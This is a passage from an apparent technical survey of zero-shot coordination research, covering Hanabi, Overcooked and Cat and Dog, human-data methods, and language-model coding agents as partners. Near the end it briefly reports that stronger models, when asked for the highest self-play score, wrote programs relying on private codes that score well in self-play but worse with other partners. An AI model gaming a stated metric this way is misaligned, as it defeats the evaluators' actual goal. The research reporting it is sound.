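The final agent can't tell at first whether its partner is rigid or flexible. If the partner is using a poor convention, the agent tries a better one for a few moves, then goes back to the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow. The tests used three tasks: choosing the same action as the partner over twenty rounds, meeting at one of six landmarks, and dividing up the steps of a manufacturing job. The table shows normalised returns when every convention had a different value.

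| Task | Fictitious Co-Play, rigid partners | ConventionPlay, rigid partners | Fictitious Co-Play, flexible partners | ConventionPlay, flexible partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| manufacturing | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the matching game, most other agents copied a rigid partner within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay's agent kept trying alternatives for three to six, which explains its small loss there. CoMeDi came fairly close with flexible partners in this game, scoring 48.1, but scored only 29.0 with rigid ones.

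ConventionPlay's agent also did better with flexible partners in the matching game, by 85.5 to 65.9, when all conventions were worth the same and it had no better one to steer towards. This is probably because one agent has to commit to a convention. In the manufacturing task, the researchers saw pairs of followers repeat harmless actions while each waited for the other to choose.

Grouping partners by convention can also keep common conventions from dominating training. Self-play produces some conventions more often than others, so a best response to the resulting partners favours the common ones. Sampling a convention first, then a partner who follows it, gives each convention equal weight. In a matching game with groups of unequal size, this raised returns by up to 40%. The method still relies on an assumption about future partners, which is that all conventions are equally likely.

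None of the three tasks requires a player to read hidden information from a partner's move. Trying out a convention in the matching game takes a round or two. In Hanabi, the team can lose a life if the partner misreads a hint, so an agent there could safely run far fewer experiments.

### Many games with one partner

Variety can also come from changing the game. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Coordination*, trained agents with a single partner across many tasks, using two generators that can produce billions of solvable coordination problems. A route through one kitchen is useless in the next, so the agents have to learn habits that work more widely. They outperformed competitive baselines when working with real people. This kind of variety should help most where partners fail because of unfamiliar states. It need not remove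 an arbitrary code, because a pair could use the same private code in every generated version of Cat and Dog if they all had the same light.

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, changed the agent's input to text. Their agent, R3D2, reads the state of a Hanabi game as a short passage and each possible move as a few words. A small language model turns both into lists of numbers, and another network combines them to estimate the move's value. Because the agent has no fixed list of moves, the same network can play games with two to five players.

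R3D2 agents trained only by self-play, but agents from separate runs were almost perfectly compatible in two-player games. This table averages the scores Sudhakar and colleagues report for individual pairings, with three runs of each method.

| Agent | Other runs of the same method | Independent Q-learning | Other-Play | Off-belief, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 15.8 | – | 15.4 | 3.6 |
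| Other-Play | 12.7 | 15.4 | – | 4.4 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | – |
| R3D2 | 23.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 10.8 |

Sudhakar and colleagues conclude that R3D2 learns more robust strategies than methods designed for unfamiliar partners, but the evidence is mixed. R3D2 did much better than the other methods with off-belief partners, but independent Q-learning and Other-Play agents scored far higher with each other than with R3D2. A version of R3D2 trained on all four team sizes gained about 0.3 points with independent Q-learning and Other-Play partners and lost 1.5 with off-belief partners, so varying the team size brought no clear gain with unfamiliar partners.

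The agreement between runs is still striking, because ordinary self-play agents rarely achieve it. Reading text alone doesn't explain it, since a version that read the same text but chose from a fixed list of moves agreed less well across runs. In the text version, a hint about red and the red cards it refers to share a word, which may make literal readings easier to learn than arbitrary ones.

### When partners disagree about the game

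All these methods assume that both partners know the same rules and rewards. Anwar and colleagues drop this assumption in noisy zero-shot coordination, where the program draws a true game from a known distribution and each agent sees only its own distorted copy. The agents know how the distortion works in general, but not what their partner has seen.

They show that this is still an ordinary Dec-POMDP if the state includes the true game:

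$$\tilde{s} = (s, E), \qquad \tilde{o}^i = (o^i, E_i),$$

where E_i is agent i's copy. Each agent's picture of the game becomes one more piece of private information, like the animal that only Alice can see. Existing methods then apply, and Anwar and colleagues adapted both Other-Play and maximum-entropy training.

In one test, two players each choose one of three levers. Choosing the same lever earns the amount on it, and choosing different levers loses 2, but each player sees the amounts with random errors. If different levers look best to them and each follows their own figures, they fail to match. Over 16 rounds, each player also sees which lever the other pulled, which hints at the amounts the other has seen. How much to trust that hint depends on how accurate the partner's figures are.

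Agents trained with one fixed level of error could not make use of a better-informed partner, so a mixed pair did only as well as two players with the worse information. Agents trained across a range of error levels did much better. When one saw the exact amounts and the other saw very noisy ones, they scored about as well as if both had seen the exact amounts. They still coordinated well when each had only a rough idea of how accurate the other's figures were. But both agents needed this training, as pairing one of them with an agent trained at a fixed error level brought little improvement.

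## Learning the conventions of human players from their games

An agent that will play with people can learn from records of human games, which show how people use and interpret moves. A designer can train a network to imitate the players in those games. The designer can also train another agent to play well with that network, or run self-play with a penalty for departing from how the network plays.

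### Copying recorded moves

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats each recorded move as the right answer to a classification question. The network sees a player's history h and learns to give a high probability to the action a that the player took. Training minimises

$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big],$$

where D is the set of recorded games. The score doesn't appear in this formula, so the network learns common blunders along with common good moves.

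Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the original Overcooked benchmark and trained clones of human players on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

A clone learns only from positions that people reached. If it makes a move that no person would make, it enters a position for which it has less relevant training data, so its next move is more likely to be odd too. A two-player Hanabi game between experienced players lasts about 66 moves, so even if only 1% of two clones' moves are ones that no person would make, they have a 48% chance of making at least one during a game.

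Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, found that this can make a clone play very badly even with plenty of data. They used 101,096 two-player Hanabi games played by people, with an average score of 23.09, and 46,525 three-player games, with an average of 22.94. Their two-player clones averaged about 19 when playing with copies of themselves and scored zero in 11% to 18% of games. The three-player clones averaged 5 to 7 and scored zero in 66% to 76%. The human averages are inflated because the records contain no games that scored zero, but that can't explain the three-player gap of more than 15 points.

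Clones can also outscore the people they copy. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 240,000 games from the site Board Game Arena, where the average score was 15.88. Their clone averaged 19.72 when playing with itself. It always chose the most probable move, which avoids many mistakes that individual players make only occasionally.

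### Training a partner for the copy

The next option is to freeze the clone, π_BC, and train a best response to it, as if it were the only member of a set of training partners. The learner then no longer has to play like a person itself, as long as it does well with a partner that plays like one.

Carroll's team split their human games in two and trained one clone on each half, using one as the training partner and the other as the human proxy for testing. When paired with the proxy, agents trained through self-play or in a population struggled to match even a plain clone, while the best response did better than both kinds of agent. The researchers then paired agents with 60 people recruited online. The best response earned more than the other two kinds of agent in three of five kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used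 only the top pot and stood waiting for that pot's soup while its human partner filled the bottom one, whereas the best response had learned to use both pots.

These gains may come mostly from more varied training rather than from learning human habits. A clone plays more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it sees a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because population training should also have widened the range but didn't help. However, Gessler's team later raised scores with unfamiliar partners in the same game just by starting self-play from more varied states, without human data, which makes the explanation harder to dismiss.

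A best response can also learn to exploit the clone's errors. Its training score is

$$J(\pi, \pi_{BC}) = J(\pi, \pi_{human}) + e(\pi),$$

where e(π) is the amount by which the clone makes policy π look better than it would be with people. Training raises the total, and it can do so by raising either term.

Suppose that in every recorded game of Cat and Dog, Alice removed the barrier. The records never show Bob choosing with the barrier in place, so they don't determine what a cloned Bob will do when he sees only the light. The clone will still give some answer. If it happens to answer "cat" 90% of the time when the light is on and "dog" 90% of the time when it is off, signalling earns 8 in training and removing the barrier earns 5. Alice's best response is then to signal, using a convention that came from noise in the clone. A real person wouldn't know what the light meant, and if he guessed,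 she would earn 0 on average.

There are signs that agents optimized to play with one clone of human players overfit to that clone. Carroll and colleagues wrote a planner that computed near-optimal moves for playing with one clone. It got stuck in loops when paired with a second clone, although both clones imitated people from the same pool. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained a best response to a clone. The two averaged 23.19 points together, while the clone averaged only 19.72 with itself, and Hu and colleagues suspected that the best response was overfitting to the clone's flaws.

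### Self-play with a penalty

The third method starts from the clone's weights and continues with self-play, but penalises the agent for drifting away from the clone. Dizdarević and colleagues minimise

$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{PPO}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{BC}(\cdot \mid h)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

where L_PPO is the ordinary self-play loss, which favours moves that lead to higher scores. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clone's choices and the agent's, grows quickly if the agent almost rules out a move that people often make.

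With λ = 0, this is ordinary self-play from a human starting point, and nothing keeps the agent close to human play. With λ = 1, the score has no effect and the agent only copies the clone. With values in between, the agent can correct the clone's mistakes where they lose points, but the penalty favours human habits where other habits would work equally well. In Cat and Dog, even a small penalty would favour whichever light code people use.

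Dizdarević's team trained eight two-player Hanabi agents that differed only in λ. The table shows how often each agent's preferred move matched a person's move in unseen games, and its results in 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

| λ | Human moves matched | Perfect games | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 61% | 1,599 | 0 |
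| 0.20 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 66% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone matched 67% and averaged 19.53. The highest average was 23.42, at λ = 0.13. The agents with λ = 0 and 0.01 also scored well when playing with themselves, but when paired with the clone they did worse than two copies of the clone. At the largest values of λ, the agent is brittle like the clone and begins to lose whole games again.

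### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues used penalised self-play to build standard test partners, because tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. Their 147,621 games all came from the site hanab.live, whose players follow the H-group conventions, which the community publishes and teaches. The team made four bots, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Each began as a clone and then went through five billion steps of self-play, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

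The organisers released only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, to encourage methods that need little human data. For each team size, 1,000 games are for training and the rest are for validation. The bots run on the organisers' server, so entrants can't train against them. An entrant registers an experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games for each team size. In an optional second task, entrants predict people's moves in games the organisers have kept back.

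The self-play stage made the bots much sturdier than the clones. They average 22.55 and 22.97 with two players and 20.88 and 21.21 with three, and score zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. To find out whether they still played like people, the researchers made several checks:

- The two-player bots predicted 63% of people's moves in unseen games, compared with 67% for the clones. With three players the figures were 44% and 51%.
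- The bots gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much about the cards they played.
- One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two bots as teammates. An agent that began as the same clone and trained without the penalty averaged only 6.93 with the two bots.
- In one game that the researchers annotated move by move, a bot team followed the H-group conventions 88% of the time.

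All these checks compare the bots with clones or records. The researchers had not yet tested the bots with people, and two players can give the same number of hints but mean different things by them. Fukushima and Puphal later found that a clone trained on the released games had lost some of the players' rarer conventions.

The table gives the average scores of the published baselines with the bots. The last two rows show the scores possible using all the human games.

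| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a penalty | 1,000 | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | none | 9.91 | 14.62 |
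| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | all | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| The bots with each other | all | 22.76 | 20.86 |

The best two-player baseline, the off-belief agent, used no human games. The team had no three-player version of it to test. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods make poor use of small human datasets. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the off-belief agent had a recurrent network while the best-response agent's network had no memory, and DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games in each setting.

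With all the data, a best response scores within 0.2 points of the two-player bots' own average. This score probably overstates its ability, because its training partner and the bots come from the same records. If the clones share a flaw, the bots may still have it, and an agent that exploits the flaw will still score well.

The prediction task measures a different skill from cooperation. Its score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the person's actual move, so lower is better. An agent that gave 20 moves equal probability would score about 3.0. The two-player clone had the best score of any baseline, 0.86, but was the worst partner. The best response scored 10.82 because it gave many human moves almost no probability, yet it was the second-best partner.

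Chirra and colleagues have reached the highest two-player score since then, 21.75. They also used penalised self-play, but they penalised the agent for deviating from a program that a language model wrote from a description of the conventions.

### Search that stays close to human play

Hu and colleagues combined a penalty with both a best response and search, in which an agent simulates possible continuations before it moves. Ordinary search can pick moves that no person would expect. Hu's team therefore used piKL, a search method that Jacob and colleagues had introduced in 2022, which chooses action a with probability

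$$P(a) \propto \pi_{BC}(a \mid h)\,\exp\!\big(Q(h,a)/\lambda\big),$$

where Q(h, a) is the value that the simulations give to the move. Suppose people choose one hint 90% of the time and another 10%, and the search finds that the rarer hint is worth one more point. At λ = 10 the agent chooses the rarer hint 11% of the time, at λ = 1 it does so 23% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 almost always.

The full method that Hu's team built on it, called piKL3, has three steps.

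1. *Build a better model of people.* The program plays 250,000 games using this search, with values of λ around 1, 2, 5 and 10 to represent players of different strengths, and trains a new network to imitate them. Depending on λ, the new model averages between 21.81 and 22.66 with itself, compared with 19.72 for the original clone.
2. *Train a best response to that model.* The training target becomes

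$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(h_{t+1}, a'), \qquad a' = \arg\max_a \big[Q(h_{t+1}, a) + \lambda \log \pi_{BC}(a \mid h_{t+1})\big],$$

   with λ = 0.1. If people make one move 50 times as often as another, the rarer move has to be worth at least 0.39 points more before the agent prefers it. This makes it less tempting to exploit small errors in the model.

3. *Search again during play.* With λ = 2, the agent keeps to its trained policy unless the simulations show that another move is much better. This guards against serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

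The researchers recruited 56 testers from forums, social media and Hanabi groups. Each played one game with an expert who had over 500 hours of experience, one with the new agent, and one with a best response to the original clone. The players couldn't chat and didn't know who their partners were.

| Testers | With an expert | With the plain best response | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
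| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The first row includes two newcomers. Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts, but the standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points leave that lead uncertain, and the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents, for a total of 224 games. They averaged 22.23 points with the new agent and had perfect scores in 32% of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the plain best response. Neither the difference in average score (p = 0.097) nor the difference in perfect scores (p = 0.058) quite reached the usual standard of significance. The budget didn't allow each step to be tested separately, so it isn't known which steps helped.

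### Whose conventions?

The challenge draws its "human conventions" only from games played by one online community that studies a written system. Fukushima and Puphal describe their own sample from the same site as "taught play, not typical human play". The released games are even more selective, since none scored below 13.

The experiment with 56 testers suggests that it matters whose games an agent learns from. Hu and colleagues recruited their experts from a Hanabi group on Discord, and they attribute the experts' success with one another partly to a few well-known sets of conventions. With beginners, the experts averaged only 9.12 points. The beginners' mistakes can't fully explain this low score, because the same beginners scored over five points more with agents trained on Board Game Arena games. An agent that played exactly like the experts might be a poor partner for most people who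 own the game.

Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the H-group conventions are a collection of techniques that players mix according to their strength, so the records contain many styles. That is true, but all these styles belong to one system. A better defence is that every convention belongs to some group of people, and a group that teaches its conventions is a reasonable one to aim for because its members can already cooperate with strangers. Fukushima and Puphal found a convention gap of 22.1 percentage points for pairs who had played only one game together in their sample and seldom appeared in it otherwise, not far below the 26.6 for pairs with five or more games together. An agent that learns the system could join any of these players. This defence holds as long as the agent's designers say which group it was made for and don't present its score as a result for people in general.

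Even naming the group of players may not be specific enough. Chirra and colleagues tested level-4 off-belief agents with the challenge's two-player bots and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the same community that follows the introductory H-group conventions. They averaged 19.70 with the challenge's bots and 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The challenge's bots may handle a partner's unusual habits better because their networks take the whole game into account.

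## Stating conventions in words, and language models as partners

Two Hanabi players can agree on a convention in one sentence, such as "if I point at several cards, play the newest one", without any practice games. Either player can make the same agreement with the next partner. In Cat and Dog, the sentence "on means cat" would make the light worth 10 with every partner who had heard and followed it. Chirra and colleagues point out that zero-shot coordination, as researchers usually define it, leaves out partners who have never trained together but have agreed on what some actions mean.

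To use such an agreement, an agent needs a way to translate the words into moves. A language model or a programmer can provide one.

### Instructions during self-play

Hu and Sadigh's method InstructRL, introduced in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023), uses a language model to steer self-play towards a convention that a person has described. The language model receives the instruction and a short description of what the agent observes, and its scores for the possible actions become a prior policy. Q-learning or PPO then trains the agent, with a penalty that keeps it near the prior. InstructRL is similar to self-play with a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from human play, but it needs only a one-sentence instruction instead of recorded games.

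Agents in Cat and Dog need little steering toward a convention. Suppose the instruction is "turn the light on for a cat", and the language model gives "on" nine times the probability of "off" when the animal is a cat. If Alice picks the action with the highest Q + λ log p, where p is the action's probability under this prior, then at λ = 0.1 "on" gets an advantage of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22 points. This is too small to outweigh a real difference in reward, but the two settings are worth the same when training begins, so it determines which code Alice tries first, and Bob learns that code from her.

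In Hanabi, different instructions produced agents that were about equally strong but played differently. People coordinated better with an agent when they knew its instruction. The instruction therefore sets the agent's convention during training, and human partners can read it afterwards to learn that convention, though those who haven't read it still have to guess.

### Conventions as extra actions

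Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024), in *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, had people do the translating. They took the basic H-group conventions and wrote each one as four pieces of code:

$$C = \langle I, \pi_I, F, \pi_F \rangle$$

I is the condition under which a player may start the convention, and π_I picks the ordinary Hanabi move that starts it. F is the condition under which a partner may complete it, and π_F picks the move that does so.

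Under one convention, a hint that touches several cards refers to the newest of them. Suppose a teammate holds two red cards, and the newer one is a playable red 1. Condition I holds, so the agent can choose "start this convention", which gives the hint "red". The teammate's software infers from the last round of moves that the convention may be in progress and offers an option to complete it by playing the newest red card. Bredell and colleagues call choosing this option "subscribing". The teammate can also decline and do something it values more.

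The agents never announce which convention they are using, so they still communicate only through legal moves. The code defines what a hint means, and the agent learns from rewards when to give it, using ordinary Q-learning to estimate the value of each option.

Bredell and colleagues first tested their own conventions in a small version of Hanabi with two colours and a maximum score of 10. Rainbow, the Q-learning agent, reached about 7.6 with ordinary moves. When it could choose only among conventions, it learned much faster and finished slightly higher. Offering about half the conventions alongside the ordinary moves worked nearly as well, which matters because nobody could write a convention for every position in the full game. In full Hanabi, adding conventions as extra actions shortened training and raised the final scores of teams of three to five.

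They also report better cross-play between separately trained agents. However, they trained ten agents for each team size and showed results for the combination with the best average, so the scores are higher than a typical combination would get. The method also leaves the ordinary moves available, and agents could still give those moves private meanings during self-play.

### Codes that only seem natural

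A language model can read the rules of a game and play without training on it. Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small games, including a narrow tunnel where one of two players must give way, Cat and Dog, and games with several rounds in which players could form a code as they played. They used a text agent, which reads a description of the situation and picks one move at a time, and a code agent, which writes a program for both players in a single reply, and the program then plays. The researchers told both agents in their prompts that they would meet independently developed partners.

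Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each treated a different code for the light in Cat and Dog as the natural one. Gemini noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but still settled on one to avoid paying for the barrier. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, never considered leaving.

A model that consistently treats one code as natural should at least be able to coordinate with a copy of itself. Hayler's team tested this by telling each model that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the barrier then fell from about 75% to about 5%. The rest of the time it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did the same even without being told that their partner was a copy. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually found the sensible policy of removing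 the barrier as Alice and leaving as Bob on seeing only the light.

The programs were more consistent within a model than across models. Gemini's programs scored 10 with one another in Cat and Dog, because they all used the same code, but averaged −1.63 with programs by other models. Runs of one language model can therefore agree well because of a habit that other models don't share.

The failures in a small version of Hanabi looked similar. In one game, Gemini hinted "1" to point out a new, playable red 1, but the hint also touched an older yellow 1 that was now useless. GPT-5.2 relied on a common rule among human players, that hints should never touch useless cards, and played the older card. The team had only one life, so this mistake left it with a score of zero.

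### What a change of names does

Unlike most reinforcement learning agents, language models respond to the names used in a game. When Hayler's team renamed Alice's options "red light" and "blue light" without changing the payoffs, the GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B leave even more often.

Many of the programs relied on an ordering. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which gave the reverse code. Alphabetical order wouldn't settle which animal comes first for designers who work in different languages, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

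Names can also help agents coordinate. In one card game with two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8, nearly all the programs matched A with card 1 and C with card 2. They averaged 9.53 out of 10 with programs by other models. Methods that ignore names would have to settle for the safe option. In a version where the only perfect code matches A with card 2, the average with other models fell to 6.48. Some programs followed the payoffs, while others still matched the letters and numbers in order.

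Another game offered one lever with a reward of 1.01 and another marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably picked the lever with the better reward. Either rule would have worked if every player had used it. A meaningful label adds another possible rule, and players may disagree about whether to use it.

### Sharing a principle instead of a code

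Developers who can't foresee the game, and so can't agree on what a light will mean, can still agree on how to choose a policy. Hayler and colleagues call a short written statement of this kind a coordination-friendly definition. Under their definition, the model should avoid any policy that depends on an arbitrary convention. The two checks are whether a different, equivalent signalling convention could replace the one in use, and whether two players in the same position could swap the roles that the policy gives them.

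The first check replaces Other-Play's relabelling with the model's judgement, so nobody has to list the game's symmetries. It works well in Cat and Dog. The table shows the average scores of programs written by five models.

| Cat and Dog | Both players from one program | Programs from separate runs of one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| without the definition | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
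| with the definition | 5.50 | 4.55 | 4.46 |

Alice needs to read the definition more than Bob does. If she removes the barrier, any sensible Bob will name the animal he sees, whether or not he has read it. If only Bob has read it, Alice may still use the light, and he will then leave and take the reward of 0.5.

When text agents played with copies of themselves, the definition reduced the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped programs much less, except in Cat and Dog and the lever game with the arrow. It could also do harm, as in the bridge game, where two players must not both stay on the bridge. Each text agent sometimes waited for the other to go first.

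The definition lowered scores most where forming a code was the right strategy. Hayler's team made a ten-round version of Cat and Dog in which the players can learn from each result. Without the definition, Grok averaged 95.8 out of 100 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both revealed the answer in every round and scored exactly 50. Serious failures fell from 4% of games to zero for Grok and from 16% to zero for GPT-5.2, but this didn't justify the lower scores, especially for Grok.

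The researchers also had a program search for better wording. GPT-5.4 proposed changes, and the search kept the versions that gave Grok's programs the best cross-play in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. Under the winning definition, agents should prefer actions that "would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". This requires the agent to imagine several partners instead of judging whether a convention is arbitrary, as it does under the handwritten definition. The new definition is about a third as long and improved Grok's play as a text agent by more. It also brought modest gains for programs written by different models.

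### Programs for partners the writer never meets

Chirra and colleagues gave newer models far more freedom. Their coding agents are language models with standard programming tools, such as Codex or Claude Code. Each run lasts up to two hours and starts with a description of the game and a blank policy template. The agent writes a program, tests it, revises it and submits the version it predicts will do best with independently written partners. The official tests give only self-play scores, and the agent can't access the game's source code, the internet or any other run. Once play begins, the program runs without the language model.

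The table shows inter-seed cross-play in the six main kitchens of Overcooked V2. The first column gives the best result among six earlier methods for each kitchen, and the best method varies by kitchen.

| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| button reveals recipe, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| button reveals recipe, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| delivery signal only, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
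| delivery signal only, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| partner's choices only, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| partner's choices only, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |

In Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory, the two models' programs averaged 7.3 and 7.0 across runs, and Other-Play averaged 4.8. When players had to remember the cards themselves, the programs scored 6.5 and 6.9, pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games, and earlier methods scored almost nothing. With sixteen cards, both models' programs averaged 8.0, while ordinary PPO never learned to score.

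On average, the programs improve most on earlier methods in the two kitchens with only a delivery signal, where cooks have to form a code during play. One program by GPT-6 Astra works like this for the cook who can see the recipe:

1. Put a marker on a counter and watch which ingredient the partner adds to the pot.
2. Remember what each marker made the partner do, and reuse those that led to the right ingredient.
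3. If the partner does nothing for a long time, try another marker.
4. If the partner starts to respond differently to a marker, forget everything learned so far and begin again.

When playing the other role, the same program treats a change of marker during cooking as a correction and can set the unwanted dish aside. Two copies can therefore adjust to each other without each waiting for the other to lead. A program by Fable gives the cook 17 possible explanations of the partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates the probability of each explanation after every delivery.

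Self-play tests alone wouldn't favour such programs, since a private code would pass them just as well. Fable's notes from one run show how it dealt with this problem. It wrote alternative partners that read or sent signals in other ways, and found that some couldn't understand its program's two-marker signal. It then made the program change signals when the pot stayed empty or the wrong ingredient went in, and checked that partners working at half speed didn't trigger needless changes. One type of partner, which counted markers instead of looking at their positions, still couldn't cooperate with the program. Training with many partners uses the same idea, but here the language model creates the partners itself, based on what somebody else might reasonably have written.

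The ability that helps a model avoid private codes also helps it exploit them if the stated goal rewards doing so. When Chirra's team asked for the highest self-play score instead, stronger models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play and had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

### Hanabi with and without the written conventions

Chirra's team ran the Hanabi agents in two conditions. In one, the agents received only the rules. In the other, they also received the H-group's introductory "Level 1" conventions with worked examples, and were told in the prompt that every partner would follow them. The test partners were the human proxies from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge and the Will-Hanabi bot, which plays by Level 1 and averages 21.05 points when paired with itself.

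| Two-player agent | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rules only | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
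| Hybrid, based on Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid, based on Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

With the written conventions, Fable's programs score 20.25 with the Will-Hanabi bot, less than a point below what the bot scores with itself. No method trained from scratch reached 6. The text made much less difference with the human proxies, possibly because the proxies learned from people who mix introductory conventions with more advanced ones. Astra's programs gained slightly and Fable's lost slightly, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

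Weaker models had mixed results with the text. Claude Sonnet 5's programs improved their score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 6.02 to 12.79, but their self-play average fell from 16.80 to 11.47. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs did not improve with the bot, and their self-play average fell from 13.82 to 1.54. A half-implemented convention can be worse than none, because a player may act on a meaning that its partner's code does not give to the move.

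In three-player games, the conventions also produced the *finesse*, a move that relies on a card nobody has hinted at. Suppose the red stack stands at 1, the second player unknowingly holds the red 2, and the third player holds the red 3. The first player hints "red" to the third. The second player sees that the red 3 can't be played yet, infers that they hold the missing red 2, and plays it. A simple finesse is possible on fewer than one turn in 200. Astra's programs began one in 43% of these cases, and the team completed it in 32%. Without the conventions they never completed one, and neither did PPO agents.

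### Training a network to follow a program

The programs still score about three points less than the best trained networks in Hanabi self-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game implies about the hidden cards. A recurrent network learns to do this well, but it can't read a page of conventions. Their hybrid trains a network by self-play and adds a penalty for disagreeing with the program:

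$$L(\theta) = L_{SP}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{code} \mid h)\big]$$

Here L_SP is the self-play loss and a_code is the move that the program would make after history h. With λ = 0.2, the value they used, the penalty is 0.14 if the network gives that move a probability of 50%, and 0.92 if it gives it 1%. The network can still choose a different move where the score clearly favours it.

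The average is over games that the network itself plays. Unlike a set of human games, a program can supply a move in any position, so a suggested move is available in every position the network reaches. The self-play part uses PPO with a high entropy bonus, which on its own makes separate runs agree with each other but not with people.

The hybrid based on Astra's programs scored 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot and 21.75 with the human proxies. The score with the bot is higher than the bot's self-play average, presumably because a better player in one seat raises the team's score. The score with the proxies is also impressive, because the hybrid used no recorded games and still came within a point of the 22.59 reached by a best response to clones trained on all the human games.

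The hybrid's lead over off-belief learning with the proxies is less certain, because Chirra's team measured 19.70 for the off-belief agents, while the organisers of the challenge had reported 21.04. The hybrid's advantage with the Will-Hanabi bot also disappears in larger games. With five players, Astra's programs averaged 20.91 with the bot and the hybrids based on them averaged 20.03, although the hybrids still did better with one another.

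### Why the two studies reached different results

Hayler's team concluded that language models coordinate badly even in tiny games, and Chirra's found them better than every earlier method in two much larger ones. Both results can be right. (Chirra worked on both studies.)

One difference was the models used. Hayler's programs came mainly from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models of that generation. When Chirra's team asked GPT-6 Astra for a program in a single reply, as Hayler's team had done, its programs still beat the best trained agents in nine of ten environments, all except Hanabi. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on testing or revising the programs.

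Revision helped further. In all 30 combinations of model and environment, the final program did better across runs than the first one the agent submitted for testing. It also beat the single-reply program in 25 of the 30. The exceptions include one of the kitchens that require a code, where Astra's single-reply programs averaged 185 and its final ones 177.

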